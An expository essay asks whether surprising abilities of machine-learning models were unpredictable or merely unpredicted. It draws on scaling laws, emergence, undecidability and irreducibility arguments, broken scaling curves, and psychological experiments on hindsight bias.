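# Unpredictable or Merely Unpredicted: Surprises in the History of Machine Learning

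## What it means to call a capability unpredictable

In machine learning, programs acquire their behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Developers therefore find out what a program can do largely by testing it after they build it, and the results have repeatedly surprised them. Researchers who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence cite these surprises as evidence that larger models will bring more of them, perhaps including an ability that does harm before anyone has prepared for it.

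Jacob Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, made a version of this argument that later papers built on. He began with the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", which argued that changes in quantity can bring about changes in kind. For example, uranium produces a nuclear reaction only when there is a large amount of it, packed densely enough. Steinhardt called such changes *emergence* and listed four in machine learning, which he dated to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. They range from cheap storage making it practical to learn from data to small networks suddenly generalising after very long training. He concluded that we should expect trends to break "more and more often".

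In a footnote he granted that the list "is probably subject to selection bias and recency effects", though he thought a more careful list would support his view and offered to bet on it. These biases most weaken the claim about frequency. The list doesn't count the times somebody enlarged a model and nothing strange happened, so nobody can use it to calculate how often breaks occur. A writer in 2022 will also remember 2021 better than 2001, which alone would make breaks seem to be getting more frequent. A few good cases are enough to support the simpler claim that such changes happen and will happen again.

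Expecting machine learning to surprise us is also a prediction about its future. Steinhardt thought such predictions were possible. In an earlier essay, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, he called the future uncertain but "not unknowable". So the argument from past surprises leaves open whether they were unpredictable or merely unpredicted. Answering that requires some idea of how people build these models and what they can already forecast about them.

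### Training, scale and scores

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, which start out random. In training, a computer has the function predict the next word in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual word more likely. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Engineers choose the data and the learning procedure, but nobody enters the fact that apples grow on trees, as an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out.

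The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts the next word. It is the average, over all words, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39.

*Scale* means the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computing power used, measured in arithmetic operations. Loss falls so regularly with scale that a simple formula, called a *scaling law*, fits the trend. The simplest form is L = a · C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from small, cheap models. If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in computing power would multiply the loss by about 0.89. A company can therefore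 estimate an expensive model's loss before paying to train it. The curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, but nobody has derived them from a law of nature. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes them as empirical observations, which theorists have since tried to explain.

People use language models for tasks such as adding numbers, answering exam questions or writing code, and a model's score on one such task is its *downstream performance*. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall smoothly even when the loss on some kinds of text changes abruptly. The central argument of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) is that general performance improves predictably with scale, while performance on a specific task can appear abruptly. Arithmetic is a common example. On a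 test with sums of up to three digits, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computing power and then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but only at about 10²³.

### What the definition of an emergent ability rules out

Both arithmetic results come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of such cases and supplied the definition that most later writers use. On this definition, an ability is emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Wei, Tay and colleagues concluded that such abilities therefore "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models".

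That sentence is nearly true by definition. To extrapolate is to plot the small models' scores on a task against their scale and extend the line. If every small model scores at chance, the line is flat, and so is its extension. But this is a failure of one method on one kind of data, and a forecaster who uses something else may do better. Steinhardt's earlier essay mentions melting ice as a simple case of emergence. Someone who had measured only the hardness of an ice block between −20 and −1 degrees would extrapolate to a solid block at +5. Melting is a sudden change of kind, but someone who knew the melting point could easily predict it.

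Wei and colleagues do not keep to the careful wording throughout. They write in their introduction that performance on certain tasks "cannot be predicted ahead of time", a far stronger claim that does not follow from the definition. Near the end, they say they hope a better understanding of emergence would let researchers predict what future models can do, which would make no sense if the stronger claim were true. CSET also found that the formal definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's case depends on both.

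Other methods were available. Wei and colleagues examined the loss on six tasks and found that it improved even in small models that scored near chance, so those models held information that the scores did not show (how much of the jumps comes from the scoring is disputed). But they could not use this to estimate the scale at which an ability would appear. In a follow-up post, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, Steinhardt offered two rules of thumb that don't require a curve. The first is that an ability can be expected to appear if it would help a model lower its training loss and current models lack it. The second is that complicated strategies can be expected to displace simple ones as models grow. Steinhardt says the first rule covers arithmetic well but covers less clearly the gains that large models make when they write out their reasoning step by step, so he needed the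 second. This is weak evidence of foresight, since he knew the cases when he wrote the rules, and neither rule can be used to predict when an ability will appear. Still, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey, has a whole section on methods of forecasting emergent abilities, which suggests that "emergent" does not mean that no forecast is possible.

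### Predictable from what, by what means, how early

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) takes up the general problem. Some things look unpredictable until somebody finds a new method or thinks harder, so predictability has to be relative to the power of the predictor. The paper's definition, with the notation simplified, is

Q = min E[S(f(H), v)]

Here H is the history the forecaster has seen, f is a forecasting method, f(H) is the set of probabilities it produces, and v is the outcome. S is a penalty for error, such as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and E averages the penalty over many cases. The minimum is taken over a stated family of methods within a stated budget. Q, the unpredictability, is therefore the average penalty of the best permitted method.

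The paper gives the example of six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5% on roads that vary in bends and fog. One car does worse on roads with more bends, and a simple formula using only that variable predicts its failures well. A formula using only fog works as well for another car. Two more cars need both variables, and for the last two, neither variable helps much in a formula this simple. The cars that need both variables therefore count as predictable only if the forecaster may use both.

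A claim that a capability is unpredictable is incomplete unless it specifies five things: the target and how precise the forecast must be; the *available information*, meaning everything a forecaster could have known at a stated date; the class of methods allowed; the *lead time*, meaning how long before the outcome the forecast must be made; and the resources the forecaster may use.

Information, lead time and cost can each change whether a capability counts as unpredictable. Wei and colleagues report 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not. A forecaster who knew only the models' sizes would have ranked them wrongly on these tasks. One who also knew their training data and design might have done better, though nobody has run the expensive experiments needed to separate the causes. Lead time matters because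 a correct warning can still come too late to be useful. Steinhardt estimated that a new capability takes between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to respond. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), a study of 466 training runs with small models, therefore always reports lead time together with accuracy. Cost needs a limit because without one a forecaster could always get a perfect answer by training the model and testing it.

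The target of a prediction causes the most confusion, because people use one word for claims of very different difficulty. Suppose that in January a company plans a model with ten times the computing power of its last one. One person predicts that some new ability will appear, which sounds like the boldest forecast. A second predicts that the model will be able to solve chess problems, and a third that it will score 60% on a particular chess test by June.

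If the old model scores at chance on 40 tasks, and the new one has an independent 10% probability of beating chance on each, the probability that it beats chance on at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. (These numbers are invented, but in 2022 Wei and colleagues found dozens of tasks in one large collection on which even the biggest models scored at chance.) The forecast that something new will appear is then almost certain to be right, even though the forecast about chess will probably be wrong. In reality the tasks would not be independent, since a better model tends to be better at many things at once. The probability of at least one success would therefore be lower than 98.5%, but still much higher than the probability of success at chess.

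The June forecast also depends on things unrelated to learning, such as when the training run finishes, whether the company lets anyone test the model, and whether somebody finds a better way to prompt it. An employee may know the schedule when an outsider doesn't, so the same claim can be predictable for the employee and close to a guess for the outsider. A more precise forecast also isn't always harder to make. If chess scores had risen steadily by two percentage points a month and stood at 50% in January, the June figure might be the easiest of the three forecasts.

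Steinhardt's argument supports the forecast that something new will appear, but it does not show that nobody can foresee any particular ability.

Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, makes a related distinction between predicting which abilities a model of a given size, trained on a given body of text, will develop and predicting all the abilities such models could ever acquire. He is fairly hopeful about the second kind of prediction. Humans write the text, so a system that learns only to predict it should need only abilities that humans have, and should develop no "alien" ones. He contrasts such systems with AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and found strategies unknown to human players.

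Even if Nolfi is right, the boundary is of limited help to a forecaster, because "everything humans can do" covers a great many abilities and doesn't indicate when a model will acquire any of them. He also assumed that language models do not learn by trial and error, but developers now train them that way, through reinforcement learning, to produce models that reason at length, as Berti and colleagues describe. The distinction holds even without that assumption, because one can forecast a model's score on a known test quite well without knowing what else the model might do.

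### Four kinds of surprise

An outcome is *unpredicted* if no correct forecast of it is on record. Whether an outcome is unpredicted therefore depends on what people forecast and wrote down, and the term covers several quite different situations.

Sometimes the outcome was *unasked*, meaning that nobody had asked about it beforehand. Nolfi writes that no one had imagined next-word prediction would produce such a wide range of abilities. If that is correct, much of what surprised people about language models was unasked. In such cases, the lack of a forecast doesn't show that the outcome was hard to predict, because nobody tried.

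In other cases, people considered the question and guessed wrong. GPT-3's developers found that their largest model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They suspected the model's design or its training objective, and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the test with much the same design and far more computing power. This is not a clean case of a failed forecast, because GPT-3's developers had attached no probability or date to their suspicion.

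A surprise may also have been *missed although a method would have worked*. The information existed and a practical method could have used it, but nobody, or nobody with influence, applied that method. This case matters to lawyers because, according to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, liability for harm depends on whether "any available and conceivable diligent method" could have predicted it. A developer's own failure to foresee the harm would therefore not settle whether the developer is liable.

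Last, the outcome may have been *unpredictable in principle*, meaning that no method could have beaten the base rate (the frequency with which outcomes of that sort occur) using only the information available beforehand and fewer resources than it took to produce the outcome. For example, suppose a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time. The best forecast before each toss is a 0.7 probability of heads, which has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecaster can lower that error only by learning something about the individual toss.

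Because of that "unless", anyone making even this strongest claim must state which body of information it is relative to. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to not knowing what one could know from uncertainty due to randomness. It notes that, in theory, a fully deterministic system is predictable to someone who has observed it in every possible context. A model that does not exist yet would have to be built before anyone could observe it this way.

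The cases can overlap. "Unasked" and "asked and missed" describe what people did, which we can often establish from the record. Whether a method would have worked is a question about what was possible, so an outcome that nobody asked about may or may not have been foreseeable. The usual mistake is to see that nobody predicted an outcome and conclude that nobody could have.

Different kinds of surprise need different remedies. When nobody asked about an outcome, researchers can pose more questions and test for more things; as CSET remarks, nobody can predict a capability that they did not think to measure. When forecasters asked but were wrong, they can keep score, learn how wide their error margins should be, and look for better evidence. When a working method went unused, somebody has to use it next time. Money and effort can improve forecasting in all three cases. If an ability is unpredictable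 in principle, money and effort can produce nothing better than a good estimate of the base rate, and developers who want protection need measures that work without a forecast, such as testing a model repeatedly while it trains and restricting its use until the results are in.

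## Theoretical limits on prediction

If an ability is unpredictable in principle, forecasters cannot be faulted for missing it. Mathematicians, physicists and philosophers have given several arguments that some outcomes are unpredictable in this sense, and writers on AI have borrowed them. Whether these arguments apply to trained models depends on premises that are easy to overlook.

### Undecidable questions about programs

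In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if that property meets two conditions. The first condition of Rice's theorem is that the property concerns which outputs the program gives for which inputs, not how the program is written. The second is that the property is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it. "Has fewer than 100 lines" fails the first condition, and a computer can easily check it. "Prints the word *attack* for some input" meets both.

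The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program eventually stops. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm solves it for every program. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any given program prints *attack*. To find out whether a program P stops, someone could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints *attack*. The new program prints the word exactly when P stops, so checking it would reveal whether P stops. No algorithm can do this for every P, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

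People can still answer the question for some particular programs. For example, a one-line program that prints *hello* and stops will never print *attack*. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, including those designed to defeat it, but a procedure can still answer correctly for many programs and give "don't know" for the rest.

A language model is also much more limited than the programs in the proof, which may run forever and use unlimited memory. The model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word, so it always stops if its developers cap the length of its replies. It also reads a limited length of text, so there are only finitely many possible prompts. Nobody could try them all, since a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 words. But the obstacle is the amount of computation required, and a forecaster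 may get round it by sampling prompts or by understanding how the model works.

Mathematicians have proved that some questions about language models are undecidable, but only for idealised models. For example, *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a text on the theory of language models, reports that no algorithm can find the most probable text for every recurrent network. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads one word at a time and updates an internal memory. In the proof, the network simulates an arbitrary computer program, which requires unlimited numerical precision that no physical network has.

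Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can check whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy some standard we set. They point out that engineers can still build an unlimited number of systems with proven behaviour by combining operations already proved safe, and they recommend designs that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this helps only with a fixed system. If a system can rewrite itself, a guarantee has to cover every configuration it might turn into, and he argues that no algorithm can provide such a guarantee. He grants that questions about one fixed, finite system are decidable, though the computation may take too long to be practical.

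This dispute is about guarantees, but a well-founded probability of 90% would be enough for someone who wants to know whether next year's model will solve chess problems.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its goals. He cites Rice's theorem in support, but his proof doesn't use it. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, he argues, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

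The proof applies at most to someone who predicts every decision unaided. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal, and someone who runs a copy of a chess program can know what the original will play without being good at chess. The proof also does not apply to cases like GPT-3's arithmetic, because GPT-3's developers could add three-digit numbers themselves.

Most capability forecasts are about results, not individual actions. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which moves it would make but could predict that it would try to win. A forecaster can likewise estimate whether a program will beat the champion without predicting its moves. Yampolskiy also concedes that unpredictability "does not imply that better-than-random statistical analysis is impossible". His thesis is therefore compatible with forecasts that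 beat the base rate, which makes it weaker than a claim of unpredictability in principle.

### Processes without shortcuts

An astronomer can predict the date of an eclipse a century ahead without calculating the moon's position on every day in between. Other processes seem to have no such shortcut. A *cellular automaton* is a row of black and white cells, and a fixed rule produces each new row by setting every cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its neighbours. For some rules, nobody knows how to find the millionth row without computing every row before it.

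Stephen Wolfram, in *What’s Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), calls such processes *computationally irreducible* and argues that machine learning depends on them. He trained simple systems resembling cellular automata through a series of small random changes, and the systems that succeeded worked in ways that looked too complicated to summarise. He infers that a system whose behaviour we can know in advance must be reducible and so cannot use the full power of computation. He expects the processes inside trained networks to be irreducible but has not proved this.

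The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea in the 1990s to define *weak emergence*. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. Havlík (2025) makes a related case for neural networks in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* Each artificial neuron follows a simple rule that engineers understand completely, yet he considers it practically impossible to predict when a network will acquire a particular ability.

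For a neural network, the simulation is the training run, so anyone who can pay for the full run can discover even a weakly emergent ability. The limit applies to predicting the ability without paying for the full run.

How much computational irreducibility limits prediction depends on how exact the answer has to be. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced cellular automata with coarser ones that reproduce their large-scale behaviour without the small-scale detail. They found that an irreducible process can become predictable at the coarser level. *Prediction* (2010) makes a similar point about an office, where the path of each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the temperature an hour from now is easy to guess.

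Wolfram accepts this as a "loophole" and cites the smooth curves that researchers see during training as an example. A large model's loss is therefore something like the temperature of the office. Nobody has established whether a model's ability to add or to write a working program is more like the temperature or more like the position of one molecule.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) build a stricter sense of emergence on the same point. They write that in complexity science, a system has emergent properties when a few large-scale variables are enough to predict its behaviour without the microscopic details. Engineers, for instance, can predict how water flows from bulk properties such as pressure, without tracking molecules. Emergence in this sense requires neither surprise nor a sudden jump. It almost reverses the usual link between emergence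 and unpredictability, because it makes prediction easier for anyone who has found the right variables, whereas nobody can predict a weakly emergent feature without a full simulation.

Most claims about emergence in language models are unproven by this standard. Krakauer and colleagues do not accept a jump like the one in GPT-3's arithmetic as evidence by itself, because it doesn't show that anything inside the network reorganised. A program may not work at all until its final loop is added, and nobody would call that sudden improvement emergent. They think that training on vast amounts of human text may "program" a network in much the same way.

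"Unpredictable or Merely Unpredicted" takes OthelloGPT more seriously. Researchers trained this network only on legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board. The paper still considers the evidence weak that the network uses this representation, and another study described the network as a "bag of heuristics".

Krakauer and colleagues also say that nobody has conclusively shown these abilities to be unpredictable, given the training data and the models' size. But they have no theory for distinguishing tasks that need a new internal structure from tasks that need only a bigger model. The missing shortcut may therefore reflect how little researchers understand about networks so far, rather than a permanent feature of them.

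### Techniques that nobody has invented

Even a full training run doesn't settle everything a model can do, because that depends partly on what people know how to do with it. A year after developers train and test a model, somebody may find a way of prompting it that greatly raises its score on mathematics problems without changing its parameters. One such discovery was that large models do better when they write out their reasoning step by step.

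The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1950s that nobody can predict the future course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it.

The second premise matters most for forecasts about AI, and it is nearly a logical truth. A forecaster who had fully described step-by-step prompting before anyone used it would have been its inventor. But the premise applies only to the content of a discovery. The semiconductor industry planned for decades on a steady increase in the number of transistors per chip, before engineers knew how to make the later chips. Someone who had watched new prompting methods raise scores year after year could also forecast a further rise without knowing what the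 next method would be. Such a forecast is riskier than one for a fixed method, because a run of inventions can stop, and it gives little indication of which tasks will benefit.

Forecasters can exclude some possibilities no matter what people invent. According to Yampolskiy, the writer Vernor Vinge described the future after superhuman machines as "unknowable", and Michael Nielsen replied that forecasters could at least rule out what the laws of physics forbid. Similarly, no prompt will make a model reliably recite a randomly chosen password that it has no information about.

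### Curves that fit the same data

Forecasters who extend a curve from small models to large ones face a more specific problem. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for performance that follows one trend for a while and then bends into another. With a single bend, or *break*, it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

Here y is a measure of performance, such as an error rate, and x is the quantity that grows, such as the number of parameters or training examples. The error cannot fall below the constant a, however large x becomes. The constant b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ sets its steepness before the break. The last bracket describes the break, which happens at scale d and changes the steepness by c. A smaller f makes the bend sharper. Each further break adds another bracket of the same form. Without any breaks,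 the formula is an ordinary scaling law plus the constant a.

The formula often extrapolates well. When Caballero and colleagues compared it with four older formulas, it extrapolated best on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. Researchers still use it as a standard of comparison. For example, *RoboJEPA* (2026) fits it to robotics models of up to 2 billion parameters and tests its predictions on models of 4 and 8 billion.

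It is weak when the break lies beyond the data. Suppose the largest observed scale is 1, with a = 0, b = 0.8 and c₀ = 0.1, so that without a break the error rate at that scale is 0.8. Now suppose there is a break at twice that scale (d = 2), with f = 0.1 and c = 1. At scale 1, the term (x/d)^(1/f) is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, so the bracket is (1 + 1/1024)^(−0.1), or about 0.9999. The coming break therefore changes the curve by about one part in ten thousand at scale 1, and by about a thousand times less at half that scale.

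Beyond the break, the error rate is half of what the unbroken curve predicts at scale 4 and a tenth of it at scale 20. The same observations are also compatible with c = −0.1, in which case the model soon stops improving.

| Scale | Error rate with no break | With a steep improvement (c = 1) | With a plateau (c = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8574 | 0.8574 | 0.8574 |
| 1 (largest observed) | 0.8000 | 0.7999 | 0.8000 |
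| 4 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

Statisticians call this problem *non-identifiability*, meaning that the forecaster cannot determine the true values of the constants from the data. The three curves differ, but by too little for real measurements to distinguish them. At an error rate of 0.8, a test would need about 25 million questions to shrink its standard error to the size of the effect, and chance differences between training runs could still hide it.

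Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 examples and averaging more than a thousand runs at each size. The curve broke at about 415 examples, but they could predict the rest of it accurately only when they included data up to at least 720 examples. They then generated noiseless points from the formula itself and still needed data up to about 415, practically at the break. They concluded that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp break far enough beyond the data.

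That conclusion applies to forecasters who have only the points on the curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) lists this uncertainty as a limitation of methods that report a single best-fitting curve. Reporting a range of curves would be more honest, but it would not show which one is right.

Information from outside the error curve might help predict a break in it. Two models with the same error rate can differ in other ways. One may give the correct answers a rising probability while its first choice is still wrong, or show changes in its internal workings. Another company's larger model may already have passed the break. Methods for predicting large models from smaller ones can use such signals, but there is no mathematical guarantee that a useful signal exists for every ability.

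### Which methods each argument limits

Rice's theorem and Popper's argument apply to every method, but only for tasks that a forecaster can usually avoid. Rice's theorem concerns giving a certain answer about every possible program, and Popper's argument concerns describing an invention before anyone has made it. Irreducibility, where it holds, rules out every exact method that takes less computation than the training run. It still allows approximate forecasts, and nobody has shown that any particular ability of a language model is irreducible. Non-identifiability limits only the methods that rely on fitting a curve to past scores, but it limits them severely, since they may be unable to distinguish a coming jump from a plateau.

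None of these arguments is enough to show that a particular ability was unpredictable in principle. Showing this for GPT-3's arithmetic, for example, would require evidence about GPT-3 itself.

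## Experiments on hindsight bias and remembered predictions

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias* and have studied it since the 1970s. People's memories are the easiest evidence to collect about a past surprise, but this bias makes them hard to use. For example, it would be a problem if someone asked researchers who worked on language models in 2020 whether they had expected GPT-3 to add three-digit numbers.

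### Judging a war after reading who won

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports experiments in which about 370 students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events. One account described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war had ended, and each group got a different ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

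| Outcome | Average estimate with no ending | Average estimate by those who read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, but the false endings also raised the estimates, so the students were not picking up clues to the true result from the account. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the estimate rose in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Only 2.1% of the students who read an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

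The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Early signs of an ability in small language models, such as a slowly improving loss on arithmetic, may similarly be easier to recognize as warnings once a larger model can add.

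A higher estimate after the event isn't always a mistake. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Somebody draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour. The chance that the fifth is blue is 50%. If it is blue, that is slight evidence that the urn holds more blue balls, so the estimate should rise (to about 57% if every mixture was equally likely at the start). The students in the first experiment might likewise have learned something about colonial wars from the outcome.

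Fischhoff ruled out the defence that students were learning from the outcome by setting tasks in which they had to ignore it. He asked 80 other students, who had all read an ending, to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who hadn't known it. Another 94 students guessed what uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points too high.

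But none of this establishes how likely a British victory really was. Fischhoff points out that nobody can disprove a claim that there was a 7% chance of nuclear war in the 1960s. His experiments measure how badly people reconstruct an uninformed view, not what probability the best available method could have given, which might have been 90% or 10%. A critic who says that anyone could have seen GPT-3's arithmetic coming may therefore be biased and still be right that it was foreseeable.

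### Misremembering one's own forecast

Fischhoff and Beyth used President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union to test whether people do better when they made an actual forecast and only have to recall it. Before the trips, students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months afterwards, 116 of them unexpectedly had to recall those probabilities as accurately as they could, and then say which events they thought had happened.

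About three-quarters of the students usually remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, 57% erred in the expected direction, towards lower probabilities, which is too close to half to mean much. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical answers. On these lines, a forecast of 20% was remembered as about 61% if the student believed the event had happened, and as about 20% if the student believed it had not.

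As a result, the surprises largely disappeared from memory. Students believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, but by their remembered forecasts, hardly anything below 30% had. Someone who misremembers this way learns the wrong lesson. If they gave an event a 30% chance but remember 50%, they may decide to prepare next time for anything with a 50% chance, and the next 30% event will surprise them again.

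How well people remember their predictions probably depends on how long ago they made them. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (Fischhoff, 1976), 40 people answered quiz questions, saw the correct answers to 25 of them, and then tried to recall their original choices, all within about an hour. They misremembered only 79 of 1,000 choices. In 52 of those 79, they remembered being right when they had been wrong. A researcher recalling in 2026 what they expected in 2019 has had far longer to forget. One reason to register predictions in advance is that a written forecast doesn't depend on memory.

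### Experimental results that look obvious

Paul Slovic and Fischhoff extended the work to scientific findings in 1977. According to Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, all the participants read how some experiments had been set up. One group also saw the results, while the other considered the same results as hypothetical. The group that saw the results found them less surprising and thought they were more likely to recur if the experiment was repeated.

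This comparison is cleaner than the first one with the Gurkha war. Suppose an experiment finds that children who watch more television learn to speak later. One person is told that this was the result, another is asked to imagine that it was, and both estimate how likely a second experiment is to find the same thing. Both are reasoning from the same finding, so their estimates should match, and the evidence doesn't justify the extra confidence of the person who heard the real result. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records that Chen and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 with 608 people and again found the bias.

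Explanations can make a result seem even more obvious. Munnich and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Wong in which people read either a true finding about teaching methods or its opposite, with or without an explanation. Findings seemed more obvious when they came with an explanation. Many papers now explain why large models can do arithmetic or reason step by step, and a reader who learns of the ability and its explanation together can't easily judge how surprising the ability was. Surveys can avoid this problem by asking people to predict a result before they see it.

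### How large the bias is, and what reduces it

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. Here d is the difference between the average answers of people who know the outcome and people who don't, divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If those answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will rate it as likelier than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. In *The hindsight bias*, an earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35, which they called small. Both meta-analyses found larger effects with almanac-style general-knowledge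 questions, so the average probably overstates the bias for real events.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 paper, two of which failed. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues, had 890 participants and found a larger effect than the average, d = 0.60, in the experiment where readers had to ignore the ending. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), ran the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though a looser analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave d = 0.12. Two failures don't outweigh a hundred or so studies, but they suggest that the size of the bias varies a good deal, so nobody can correct a particular person's recollection by subtracting ten points from it.

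Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to reduce it. In the quiz studies, which involved about 320 people, Fischhoff urged some participants to think harder and explained the bias to others, but neither had an appreciable effect. He suggested asking oneself whether one would have believed the opposite answer, but said he had no evidence that this worked. Slovic and Fischhoff then tried a similar method. They asked people to explain how an experiment could have had the opposite result, which reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

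The remedy can also backfire when people have to think of too many alternatives. Munnich and colleagues describe a study by Sanna and colleagues that also used the Gurkha war. People who had to think of two ways the war could have ended differently rated the other ending as more likely, while those who had to think of ten rated it as less likely. Apparently they took the difficulty of coming up with ten as a sign that the ending was far-fetched. Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias in their own two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 students. They suspect this was because everyone had to explain an alternative result before giving a rating, but they had no comparison group that skipped this step.

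Overall, attempts to reduce hindsight bias have had discouraging results. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Considering the opposite outcome is easy and worth doing, but it can't make a recollection good evidence of what people expected.

### When people deny that they could have known

Hindsight bias makes the past look more foreseeable than it was. People sometimes err the other way when admitting foresight would mean accepting blame. In 1991 the psychologists Melvin Mark and Steven Mellor published a study of layoffs in which they asked how foreseeable the job losses had been. Workers who had lost their jobs rated them least foreseeable, workers who had kept theirs came next, and other people in the community rated them most foreseeable. Someone who saw a layoff coming and did nothing about it is partly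 responsible for being unprepared, so it is more comfortable to believe that nobody could have known. (It is also possible that the laid-off workers really had expected it less, since those who saw it coming had a reason to find another job first.)

The same conflict arises in court. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) explain that the law is supposed to judge a defendant's care by what the defendant knew before the injury, but a court hears the case afterwards, when precautions that seemed reasonable may look inadequate. In *Looking Backward and Forward*, Bernstein and colleagues (2016) give an example from Italy, where a court in 2012 sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed 300 people. Bernstein and colleagues attribute the verdict to hindsight, but the prosecution also accused the group of having reassured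 residents, so hindsight may not be the whole explanation. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014.

If an AI model does serious harm, its developer will have a strong motive to call the behaviour unpredictable, and the people it injured to call it obvious. Either side may be sincere, so sincerity is a poor guide to which is right.

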